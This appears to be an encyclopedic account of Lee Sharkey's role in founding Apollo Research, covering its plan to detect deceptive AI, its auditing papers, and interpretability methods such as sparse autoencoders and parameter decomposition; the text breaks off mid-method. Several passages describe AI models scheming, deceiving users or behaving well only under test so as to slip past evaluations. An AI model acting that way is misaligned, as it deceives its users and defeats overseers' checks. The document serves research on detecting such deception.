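# Lee Sharkey and the founding of Apollo Research

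## The founding of Apollo Research in 2023 and its plan to join interpretability, evaluations and governance

Lee Sharkey researches mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In May 2023 he, Marius Hobbhahn and others founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. He became its chief strategy officer, and in 2025 he moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. In the AXRP podcast episode *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) said Sharkey was best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a network's internal states.

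Apollo has since become a regular outside tester of frontier models, the most capable of their day. Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists Apollo's evaluations in the system cards (reports developers publish with a model) of OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. The founders had planned to do more than testing, and Sharkey's role in the founding was mostly in that broader work. He advised the interpretability researchers and drafted Apollo's main early paper on how to audit AI.

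### The ideas Apollo started from

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. As it processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. A behavioural evaluation (an "eval") tests a model only by its outputs in a designed situation. Someone with white-box access can also examine the weights and activations.

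Apollo chose to work on a danger that behavioural evaluations may miss. Its founders called it strategic deception, in which a model seems aligned with its developers' intentions but is not. Apollo's later publications mostly use the term "scheming". Such a model might behave well in tests and badly in real use if it could tell the two apart.

A network's activations are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-wrote, names superposition as one suspected cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations, which can work because only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses this sparsity to try to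 recover the features. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction will match one feature.

### What Sharkey brought from Conjecture

According to his online CV (Sharkey, 2021), Sharkey studied neuroscience at Cambridge, wrote guidelines on treating cancer pain for the World Health Organization, and began retraining in AI and computational neuroscience in mid-2017. From 2019 the Long Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, paid him $44,668 to study how to analyse artificial agents "for the purpose of continuous monitoring and control". He was therefore working on monitoring models' internals for safety about four years before Apollo was founded.

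He then joined Conjecture, a London AI safety company, as a research engineer, according to *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a mentor page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Two of Apollo's first members worked with him there. Beren Millidge was head of research from September 2022 to May 2023, according to Millidge's CV, and Dan Braun was a research engineer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which the three wrote with others, questioned whether single neurons or directions are the fundamental units of a network and proposed regions of activation space, called polytopes, instead.

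Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from the same year, was rougher but had more influence. They built artificial activations out of known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct them. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes coefficients c = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then a reconstruction x̂ = Dc, where the columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the coefficients, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

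This objective does not directly reward finding the features that generated the data, and the three researchers thought another dictionary might reconstruct the data just as well. They were slightly surprised that the learned directions were close to the true ones. This held for values of α across almost a factor of ten, and for dictionaries from one to about eight times the size of the true set. The results were less clear on a real language model, a small one with six layers. With no list of true features to check against, the researchers relied on indirect signs, such as whether a smaller and a larger dictionary agreed. These signs differed enough from those in the toy data that the researchers asked for further experiments and did not claim success.

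They published early so that others could use the method, and others did. Tristan Hume, who donated to Apollo through the funding site Manifund, wrote that work by Sharkey and Hobbhahn had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning. His comment appears under Apollo's mid-2023 funding proposal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*.

### The announcement, the founders and the money

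Apollo Research (2023) announced itself on its website on 29 May 2023. Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues (2023) posted a longer version, *Announcing Apollo Research*, on the forum LessWrong the next day. It lists eight starting members. Hobbhahn was director and chief executive, Sharkey was "Research/Strategy Lead, VP", and Chris Akin was chief operating officer. Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni were research scientists, Braun was lead engineer, and Jérémy Scheurer was to join as a research scientist a few months later. Millidge is listed with a note that he had left on good terms for another opportunity. He dates his time at Apollo from May to July 2023, when he left to start the AI company Zyphra, so someone probably added the note after publication.

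Sharkey's title soon changed to chief strategy officer. In a hiring post from later in 2023, Apollo Research said that Bushnaq and Braun led the interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey, and that Balesni and Scheurer led the evaluations with guidance from Hobbhahn. So from early on, Sharkey advised more than he led day to day.

Accounts differ on who counts as a founder. Millidge calls himself "one of four cofounders" but does not name the other three. Sharkey writes on his forum profile that he "cofounded" Apollo, and Apollo's current team page lists Hobbhahn, but not Akin or Scheurer, as a co-founder. This first-hand evidence identifies three founders, but the fourth is uncertain. Braun has called himself a founding member, which could mean a co-founder or one of the first to join.

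Apollo began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a registered American charity whose fiscal sponsorship let the new group receive charitable donations before it had a legal form of its own. The founders expected to spin Apollo out within six to twelve months. They estimated a $1.4 million gap in their first-year budget. On 4 June they estimated that they could usefully spend $7–10 million on top of existing funds, up from their earlier estimate of $4–6 million.

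The largest grant arrived that month. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists $1,535,480 for startup costs and names interpretability and the detection of deceptive models as the new group's main research subjects. By the time of the Manifund bid, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $500,000, and smaller funders had given less than $200,000 in total. Apollo estimated that this money would support the existing team for about a year but leave too little to hire the new staff it thought it could absorb.

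### Why one organisation should do all three

The case for combining interpretability, evaluations and governance rests on a prediction by Hobbhahn and his co-authors that many routes to catastrophe include a stage at which a misaligned model hides its misalignment. If so, a good detector of deception would let researchers see whether an alignment method had worked and give developers and lawmakers concrete failures to examine.

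Behavioural tests were the available way to detect deception in 2023, and Apollo planned to start on them at once by breaking deception into component abilities and measuring each. Lukas Finnveden, a LessWrong reader, asked whether the tests would measure a model's ability to deceive or its inclination to. Hobbhahn answered that Apollo wanted to measure both, in a fixed order. Researchers would first look for the components of deception, and then for deception in general, while giving the model extensive help through prompts and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They would then gradually withdraw the help to see whether the deception persisted, and only afterwards study which training methods make it more likely.

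But the founders also expected that sufficiently capable models would "fool all behavioral evaluations". If so, an auditor who sees only outputs will eventually learn nothing from a clean result and will need white-box access. That access is of little use to someone who cannot interpret the weights and activations, and in 2023 nobody could do that well enough on a state-of-the-art model. Apollo therefore split its research into two arms that would work separately at first and later combine their work into a single set of tests. The interpretability arm was already working on a new unsupervised method and an existing approach to superposition, and planned to scale both up quickly so it could drop whatever failed. It also wanted to benchmark interpretability tools, for example by checking whether they could find a planted backdoor or recover a known algorithm from a network's weights.

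Apollo included governance in its plan because outsiders need developers' permission to inspect their models, and developers have trade secrets to protect. It wanted to work out with developers and regulators how outsiders could inspect a model securely, and to help policymakers draft the rules for audits.

The weakness in this argument is timing. Even if behavioural tests are bound to fail one day, interpretability may not be ready by then, and the founders did not claim that it would be. They promised that if their tools proved inadequate for potentially dangerous models, they would make this widely known and argue that nobody should build or deploy such models. Another reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked why they considered detecting deception the most *tractable* step as well as the most important, and got no reply in the thread.

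The founders saw four routes by which the work could matter:

- **Research.** Other groups could use the methods even if no developer ever gave Apollo access to a frontier model.
- **Auditing.** With access, Apollo could tell a developer that a model was, or might become, strategically deceptive before its release.
- **Demonstrations.** Showing dangerous capabilities in controlled settings could shift the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a model is safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do.
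- **Governance.** Apollo could supply technical advice on guidelines and legislation.

They did not expect any of this to produce safe AI by itself. They wrote that, at best, good auditing would give developers many attempts at alignment instead of one, because developers would catch a failed attempt before it did harm.

The obvious comparison was with ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. ARC Evals tested a wide range of abilities, including whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources, and in 2023 it relied mostly on behavioural tools. Apollo planned to start with deception alone, but to use fine-tuning and interpretability from the outset and do its own basic interpretability research. The founders called the two approaches complementary, and said a second team would be worth having even without these differences, because separate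 teams make partly independent mistakes. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hobbhahn and who gave Apollo $100,000 through Manifund, wrote that his own ideal agenda for a new organisation would look much like Apollo's.

### The auditing papers of November 2023

One of the first comments under the announcement was about what should happen after a test reveals a dangerous capability. Sharkey replied that he too thought the question was neglected. He discussed it at length in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Apollo published on 8 November 2023. According to the paper's contributions statement, he conceived it, drafted every section, made the first designs for the figures and did the final editing. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, whom Apollo had hired to work full-time on policy, edited it substantially.

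Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on what the system is able and inclined to do and on its affordances, the resources and opportunities open to it, such as internet access. Its abilities and inclinations depend on the network's internal structure, which comes from training, and training depends on data and computing power. Decisions about security, deployment, experimental design and governance influence all of these. Sharkey and colleagues match five kinds of audit to this causal chain, covering AI systems, security, deployment, training design and governance.

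The most useful distinction Sharkey and his colleagues drew was between three senses of "capability". A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability. A system can therefore become more dangerous without further training, so they recommended an audit for every proposal to widen a system's affordances, whether by connecting it to new tools or by publishing its weights. Earlier frameworks mainly distinguished training from deployment and could miss cases that this one covers, such as a system that learns by interacting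 with real people while it is still being trained.

The framework also gave interpretability a specific role. A behavioural test can prove that a system is capable of something, but not that the system is incapable of it, because a different prompt might still bring the behaviour out. An auditor who could see from a network's internals that it contains no knowledge of dangerous pathogens could predict that it will not explain how to make a bioweapon, whatever the prompt. Sharkey and his colleagues conceded that the field was "in its infancy" and that existing methods could not support confident claims about behaviour outside the test. They advised auditors not to overstate what behavioural evaluations guarantee, and asked developers to arrange access for interpretability research before adequate methods existed. They also argued that there is little purpose in running evaluations without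 enforceable plans for responding to a bad result, such as halting training or deployment.

Apollo Research published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* five days later. Sharkey again led the project and edited the final text, Hobbhahn contributed significantly to nearly all of it, and Millidge helped with an early draft. It reuses the five kinds of audit and is most informative on how auditing can go wrong. Audits may create false confidence, and developers may use them to hide poor safety practices. Repeated testing also acts as a filter, so the models that pass every test may include those best at deceiving the testers. Auditors in 2023 could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore. *Theories of Change* predicts that auditing will do good on balance, but only under conditions that auditors don't control: regulators must be able to enforce the findings, interpretability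 must improve, and capabilities must not jump so suddenly that a new model defeats every technique at once.

The demand for internal access soon gained wider support. Sharkey, Hobbhahn and Scheurer co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) with 18 others, and its first two authors worked at MIT and Harvard. Some researchers, however, consider the ability to query a model the right minimum, because it protects trade secrets and private data and makes audits easier to standardise.

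### Objections and the founders' replies

Critics of research like Apollo's worried that people who probe for dangerous capabilities might create a deceptive model by accident, or publish a blueprint for one. The founders called this plausible but replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm. They judged the information worth the risk for now and said they would review that judgement regularly. They also planned to test the ingredients of deception separately, such as whether a model has goals or knows what situation it is in. They compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. They kept open the option, however, of testing for deception directly in controlled environments. In the November framework, Sharkey proposed official certification, prior risk assessments and limits on reporting for such experiments, though only once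 models were considerably larger. The founders admitted that interpretability research was also risky because it could help people build more capable models, and they planned to limit such risks by controlling which research they published.

In the announcement, the founders wrote that they would prefer to rely entirely on philanthropic or public funding, and that selling audits would bring "obvious perverse incentives". They had not decided on a legal form, but the Manifund bid, written within weeks, included a plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, within a year. The change came in January 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026). Marcus Abramovitch, who recommended the grant, said on Manifund that he would rather see a non-profit. *Theories of Change* says that an auditor with only a handful of large customers has reason to please them, much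 as financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. It proposes that regulators, rather than developers, choose the auditor. That seems right, but it requires a law, and until one exists auditors can rely only on self-restraint.

Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast, as did Anton Makiievskyi, another commenter on Manifund. Apollo replied that its research was limited by the number of experiments it could run, not by a shortage of ideas, that many of the team had already worked together, and that several members had supervised others before. It considered hiring too slowly the greater risk, because a hiring round takes about three months, whereas a group that finds it has grown too quickly can postpone the next round. This answer is only partly reasonable, because pausing recruitment does not undo the hires already made.

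Hubinger also worried that a small laboratory might struggle to get access to state-of-the-art models. He feared that this would slow Apollo's work substantially, and that Apollo might draw people away from safety teams at large companies, where access is easier. Apollo's replies on Manifund covered pay, spending and the pace of hiring, but did not address this concern.

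## The interpretability team's first year, 2023 to mid-2024

Apollo's interpretability team spent its first year on two lines of research with opposite assumptions. Lucius Bushnaq led a project that assumed a network has no more features than dimensions, while Sharkey continued working on sparse dictionaries, which assume it has many more. By May 2024, Bushnaq's method had mostly failed on language models, and Sharkey and Dan Braun had found a better way to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

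### Who led what

The August 2023 hiring post listed Sharkey as an advisor to Bushnaq and Braun, but an Apollo report from December 2024 lists him as "interpretability lead and CSO" (chief strategy officer). The contribution statements in the team's papers describe his work more precisely.

Bushnaq's project produced two papers in May 2024. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) covers the theory, and *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) covers the method and experiments. Bushnaq developed the theory and chose the direction of the experiments, and Hobbhahn managed the team. Sharkey is not listed as an author or contributor on either paper. For the SAE paper of the same month, Sharkey had the original idea, designed most of the experiments and drafted the text with substantial input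 from Braun, who led the analysis and the software. Sharkey may have advised on Bushnaq's project, but the research he demonstrably led was on sparse dictionaries.

### Withholding the results

Apollo Research told applicants in the hiring post that it was pursuing a new approach to interpretability but would not yet discuss it publicly because of "potential infohazard concerns", meaning that the information could do harm if it spread. Apollo feared that its results would help others build more capable models, and it shared none of its interpretability work for the first six months. But Sharkey's outside collaborations continued in public, and a paper on SAEs that he had supervised appeared in September 2023 with Apollo as his affiliation.

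In its review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that working without outside feedback had greater downsides than it expected, though it did not estimate their size. It remained unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time, but it planned to be more open and to ask for comments earlier. It also admitted that it had been a mistake to consult experts only informally, with no official advisers, for its first nine months. By April 2024, its official advisers were Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo.

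The method in Bushnaq's project did not work well on language models, so keeping it private probably prevented little harm. Apollo could not have known this in 2023, but outside critics might have helped it find out sooner. Apollo later became more open. Before late August 2024, it released a collection of more than 45 interpretability project ideas, which Sharkey's forum profile lists.

### The Local Interaction Basis: the theory

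Many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, a property called degeneracy. Suppose a network has three weights and its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is w₁². The loss is lowest when w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that degeneracy hides the structure interpretability researchers are looking for, and that a description of the network without this degeneracy would be easier to understand.

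They measured this freedom with a quantity from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning associated with Sumio Watanabe. If V(ε) is the volume of all weight settings whose loss is below ε, the learning coefficient, λ = ε · d log V(ε)/dε, describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε falls. In a simple case where N_free of a network's N weights are free, λ equals ½(N − N_free), so 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss.

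Two networks can have the same training loss and still compute different functions, so they replaced the training loss in the standard theory with the squared difference between a modified network's outputs and the original's. The standard theory takes the limit as ε goes to zero, but they kept ε above zero so that two networks differing only by noise would count as the same. They called the resulting 2λ the effective parameter count. How small ε should be remained an open problem.

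The theory paper describes three sources of free directions. First, if some weighted sum of a layer's activations is zero on every input, the weights that act on this sum can change without affecting the output. Second, similar dependencies can occur among the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. Third, when two neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, some of the weights around them can change without affecting the output. The practical method dealt only with the first two.

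Bushnaq and his co-authors also hoped to find modules, parts of a network that work largely on their own. Free directions in separate modules cannot interfere with one another, so a modular network should have more freedom, other things being equal, and training tends to favour networks with more freedom. The researchers conceded that this argument might fail in practice, for instance if non-modular solutions are far more common.

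### The Local Interaction Basis: the method and its results

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a new set of coordinates for a network's activations. The team knew of the evidence for superposition but tested the simpler possibility that a network has no more features than dimensions, and that these features just don't line up with neurons.

The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. For a layer's activations f, the new coordinates are f̂ = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H f. Read from right to left, the steps are:

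1. H subtracts the average activation, and U rotates the result onto its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.
2. (D^½)⁺ drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to equal variance.
3. V rotates the activations again, using the gradients of the next layer's features. It picks out the directions that most affect that layer, and the researchers drop those with almost no effect.
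4. Λ^½ scales each remaining direction by its importance to the next layer.

Step 3 distinguishes LIB from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps any direction that varies a lot, even if it doesn't affect later layers. The rotation should also make interactions sparse, so that each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. The team had not proved that the rotation always finds the sparsest arrangement.

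The researchers then drew a graph of the features and estimated the strength of each connection with integrated gradients. This method averages a feature's influence as its layer's activations rise from zero to their actual values. To test sparsity, they deleted the weakest connections until performance fell below a set level. They used PCA as the baseline throughout.

They began with five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, a task whose solution researchers already understood. Across all five networks, about 14 PCA features in the middle layer appeared irrelevant to the output, compared with three LIB features. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next layer in only three. Its features were not clearly easier to interpret, and the search for modules worked only sometimes.

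LIB did best on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories. It needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the final layer's direction scored 0.932 at telling them apart, close to the whole network's 0.946. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to the correct value for each picture, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of it. But these classifiers were only somewhat better than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels.

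The team also tried two language models, TinyStories-1M, with about a million parameters, and GPT2-small, with 85 million. In GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions tracked a word's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. A random selection of the other directions was not particularly interpretable. The researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the connections in either LIB or PCA while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and LIB's advantage over PCA was small and noisy. LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M. But the team judged that even a similar gain on GPT2-small, from about 80% of connections deleted to about 90%, would not have been enough for their purposes. They found no modules in either model and thought SAE features were easier to interpret.

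They suspected that the assumption about the number of features was wrong for language models. That is plausible, but the experiments cannot rule out other explanations, such as a poor choice of rotation.

Apollo later said it had "prematurely tried to scale the project to large models" before it was sure enough about the toy ones. It had also tried to build a whole framework and a method from scratch in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately and delayed any clear signal about whether the whole worked. The published results support this assessment, since LIB's advantage still varied from one network to the next even on modular addition.

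The theory influenced the team's work for longer than the method did. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the team's later paper on splitting up a network's weights, credits research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration.

### The MATS papers

Sharkey supervised several projects by scholars in the MATS training programme. The most important led to the September 2023 SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs (equal contributors), Robert Huben and Sharkey. It took the method Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge had tried at Conjecture and tested it more thoroughly on real language models, mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

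To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4 passages that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than neurons, random directions and PCA components. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer, perhaps because the scoring method cannot measure a feature's effect on the output.

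They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object, changing its answer took fewer edits to SAE features than to PCA components. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability of "s" as the next token.

The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They proposed training future SAEs to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations.

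Apollo Research lists three smaller MATS projects that Sharkey supervised. Benjamin Wright worked on feature suppression, an SAE's tendency to underestimate how strongly a feature is present because the sparsity penalty pushes activations toward zero. Sharkey considered the resulting improvement real but modest. Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar studied superposition across attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and resolved one form of it in a toy model. Ellena Reid worked on interpreting Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

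### Training dictionaries end to end

Sharkey took up the idea of training on outputs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). A standard SAE learns to reproduce a layer's activations, so it may use much of its dictionary for patterns in the data that hardly affect what the network does. Larger dictionaries can also split one feature into many narrower ones, and in the extreme case an SAE could give every data point its own entry, which would explain nothing.

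The standard method trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to minimise ‖a − SAE(a)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where a is the layer's activation vector. In end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues replaced a with SAE(a) and ran the rest of the network with its weights fixed. They then minimised the same penalty plus the KL divergence, which measures how much the new predicted probabilities differ from the original ones.

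An SAE trained on this objective could lead the network to the right predictions through a different computation. The researchers therefore tested a third version that also penalised differences between the new and original activations in all later layers.

They trained all three on GPT2-small with 400,000 text samples of 1,024 tokens each and dictionaries that began with 46,080 entries. They compared the methods across a range of sparsity penalties, then picked three SAEs from layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the model's loss was 3.139.

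| Training method | Features active per data point | Dictionary entries in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both new methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard method did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the standard method did not noticeably improve with a larger dictionary or twice as much data.

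Because of the loophole, purely end-to-end SAEs reproduced later activations poorly, and two that started from different random numbers learned quite different features. The version with the extra penalty avoided both problems, which makes it the more convincing of the new methods. In automated scoring of about 200 features per SAE, its features were at least as interpretable as those of standard SAEs.

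Comparing methods by loss favours those trained to preserve the model's predictions. Braun and his co-authors replied that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the features are the units the network uses. Like most SAE research of the time, the study had no list of true features to check against.

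### The Sparsify agenda

*Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda of 3 April, set out how better dictionaries might eventually make AI safer. Sharkey judged methods by how well they traded off a description's accuracy against its length. A network's raw weights describe it perfectly but are far too long a description, so he wanted researchers to look for descriptions with fewer parts that still capture most of its behaviour. He also wanted unsupervised methods to find those parts across large datasets, so researchers would not have to guess in advance which tasks a network performs.

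The agenda had five objectives, which he thought a community of researchers might make real progress on in two years or so:

- **Better SAEs.** Researchers would fix known faults, extend the method to attention and agree on benchmarks. End-to-end training belonged here.
- **Decompiled networks.** They would train an SAE at every layer, then further small networks, called transcoders, to predict each layer's features from those of the layer before. The result would be a version of the model that computes entirely with interpretable features.
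- **Circuits.** They would group features that work together across layers, perhaps with another round of sparse coding.
- **Deep description.** An automated process would explain each feature by what activates it and what it affects, then go back over the network and refine the explanations.
- **Applications.** Auditors would use the results to test models and to compare alignment methods.

The last objective was connected to Apollo's founding plan. An auditor could look for internal features associated with deception and work backwards to the inputs that trigger them, or infer that a model has a dangerous ability before anyone has found a prompt that elicits it. Sharkey wanted developers of large models to publish a decompiled version with each model, so that regulators could eventually set requirements for the model's internals.

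All of this depended on SAEs working well enough, which readers of *Sparsify* doubted. One bet that mild changes to SAEs would not produce short, understandable explanations that perform as well as a model trained with more than 75% of the original model's compute. This reader gave about a 5% chance that such ambitious interpretability would be fully achieved before AI greatly speeds up the research. Sharkey answered that he was not "totally convinced" by SAEs either, but considered them the best available tool for this purpose and thought researchers could still learn something from imperfect tools.

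The same reader argued that a full explanation of a ten-terabyte model might also need about ten terabytes, the equivalent of ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Sharkey accepted the estimate but expected AI systems to do most of the reading. He added that the amount of understanding needed depends on the use. Detecting deception, for example, might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network, if researchers could find the right part.

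Another reader, Erik, questioned whether SAEs shorten descriptions at all, since they add features and lose accuracy. Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with its data. If the same features recur across many inputs, a dictionary can be shorter than a separate account of what happens on each input. He admitted that he had no formal definition of such a description, which was a serious gap because description length was the agenda's criterion for comparing methods.

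### Apollo's review at one year

By its first anniversary, 29 May 2024, Apollo had grown from 7 to 15 full-time-equivalent staff in about eight months. It reported that new employees usually began contributing to core projects within a week or two, which partly answers the worry about rapid growth raised by the founders' critics. Money was a greater difficulty. Fundraising took up much of the leaders' time, and some candidates went to industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or meet their salary expectations.

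The evaluations team had produced the more visible result, a demonstration for the UK AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its user. It also had problems with scope. A project to show from start to finish how training for outcomes could make a model deceptive proved much too large, and the team reduced it to a small part of the question.

Apollo's evaluators did not yet have a working interpretability tool. Apollo still considered interpretability important for detecting deception and planned to test white-box methods on weak forms of strategic deception, using open models. It also thought the field needed further fundamental progress. One idea it was exploring was to connect Sharkey's work on sparse coding with Bushnaq's work on the geometry of the loss landscape.

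## The turn from activations to parameters, mid-2024 to early 2025

In the second half of 2024, Sharkey and Bushnaq combined their two lines of research in a new method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey told Filan that he came to it after noticing conceptual and practical problems with SAEs, which he and his colleagues had used for some time. Bushnaq had been looking for a theoretical foundation for decomposing networks.

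### The case against sparse autoencoders

Many researchers hoped that each entry in an SAE's dictionary would be a basic unit of the network's computation, but feature splitting in larger dictionaries had already cast doubt on this. In August 2024, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, tested the idea directly. Sharkey co-authored the paper and supervised the work at MATS with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

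They took an SAE for GPT2-small with 49,152 dictionary entries and trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 entries, on its dictionary directions. The meta-SAE expressed many of these directions as sums of a few interpretable parts. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In another test, one entry for the word "talk" became seven when the dictionary doubled in size. The meta-SAE broke most of these down into talking plus something more specific, such as a verb at the start of a sentence.

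The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Einstein is always German and always a physicist, so a single entry for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than several entries active at once. An SAE may therefore learn the combination even if the network does not treat it as a unit. The result does not show what the true units are. The meta-SAE's reconstructions were imperfect, and comparing the large dictionary with a smaller one gave similar breakdowns. Bussmann and his co-authors still thought SAEs could be useful tools.

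The arrangement of the features was also a problem. Other researchers had found that language models place the days of the week on a circle, in the right order. The superposition hypothesis does not explain this, because it implies that features overlap only for lack of room, in which case their exact positions should not matter much. In June 2024, Apollo's Jake Mendel argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that such structure is probably common. He expected that a copy built with every feature active at the right times, but with the directions placed at random, would lack information the model needs. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* was later more favourable, finding that SAEs can capture curved structures, though each feature shows only part of one.

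The most basic objection was that activations are the results of a computation that the weights carry out. Finding a feature in one layer and a related feature in the next does not explain how the weights compute the second from the first. SAE training also does not make the connections between layers sparse, and a larger dictionary has more connections to explain even if the layer does something simple. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that studying activations alone is likely to find "features of the activations" instead of the features the model itself uses. One of them agreed in the comments that the argument was not conclusive.

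SAEs also fell short in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A reader of *Sparsify* had set the threshold for success at 75%.

Sharkey and MATS scholars had also tried to extend dictionaries to attention. They could make progress by adding an SAE in one place and a transcoder in another, but he found this conceptually unsatisfying. He wanted a method that would work on any architecture without modification. When a reader of the meta-SAE post wondered how to train for the smaller units directly, Sharkey replied that Apollo was working on something he thought would do this.

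### How attribution-based parameter decomposition works

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) called the unfinished method "Sparse Parameter Decomposition (SPD)". The team published it in January 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Stochastic parameter decomposition, also abbreviated SPD, is a different, later method.

Sharkey had the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used directions and proposed the first versions of the three training objectives. Bushnaq developed the theory and a better way to measure which parts a network uses. Braun ran most of the experiments, while Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel looked for flaws in the central assumption.

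APD treats all of a network's weights as one list of numbers, θ\*. It looks for C components P₁, …, P_C, each a list of the same length, that add up to θ\*. A component can include weights from several neurons or layers. Its three objectives are faithfulness, minimality and simplicity.

**Faithfulness** requires the components to add up to the original weights. The loss is the sum of squared differences over all weights:

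L_faithfulness = Σᵢ (θ\*ᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²

This constraint is meant to prevent feature splitting. An SAE can always add narrower entries to its dictionary, but APD's components must sum to the network's weights. If a layer applies one fixed linear operation to every input, APD should find a single component for it.

**Minimality** requires that only a few components be needed for any one input. Testing every combination of components would be far too expensive, so APD estimates the importance of each from gradients, this time for the weights instead of the activations. For a network with outputs f₁, …, f_d, the attribution of component c on input x is

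A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σᵢ ∂f_o(x)/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ )² ]

Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the network on the input.
2. Work backwards from the outputs to calculate the attributions.
3. Add up only the k components with the highest attributions, and run the input again with these weights, κ(x).
4. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the original network's.

The loss for the last step is L_minimality = D(f(x|θ\*), f(x|κ(x))), where D measures the difference between the two outputs. In practice, APD fixes the average number of active components over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

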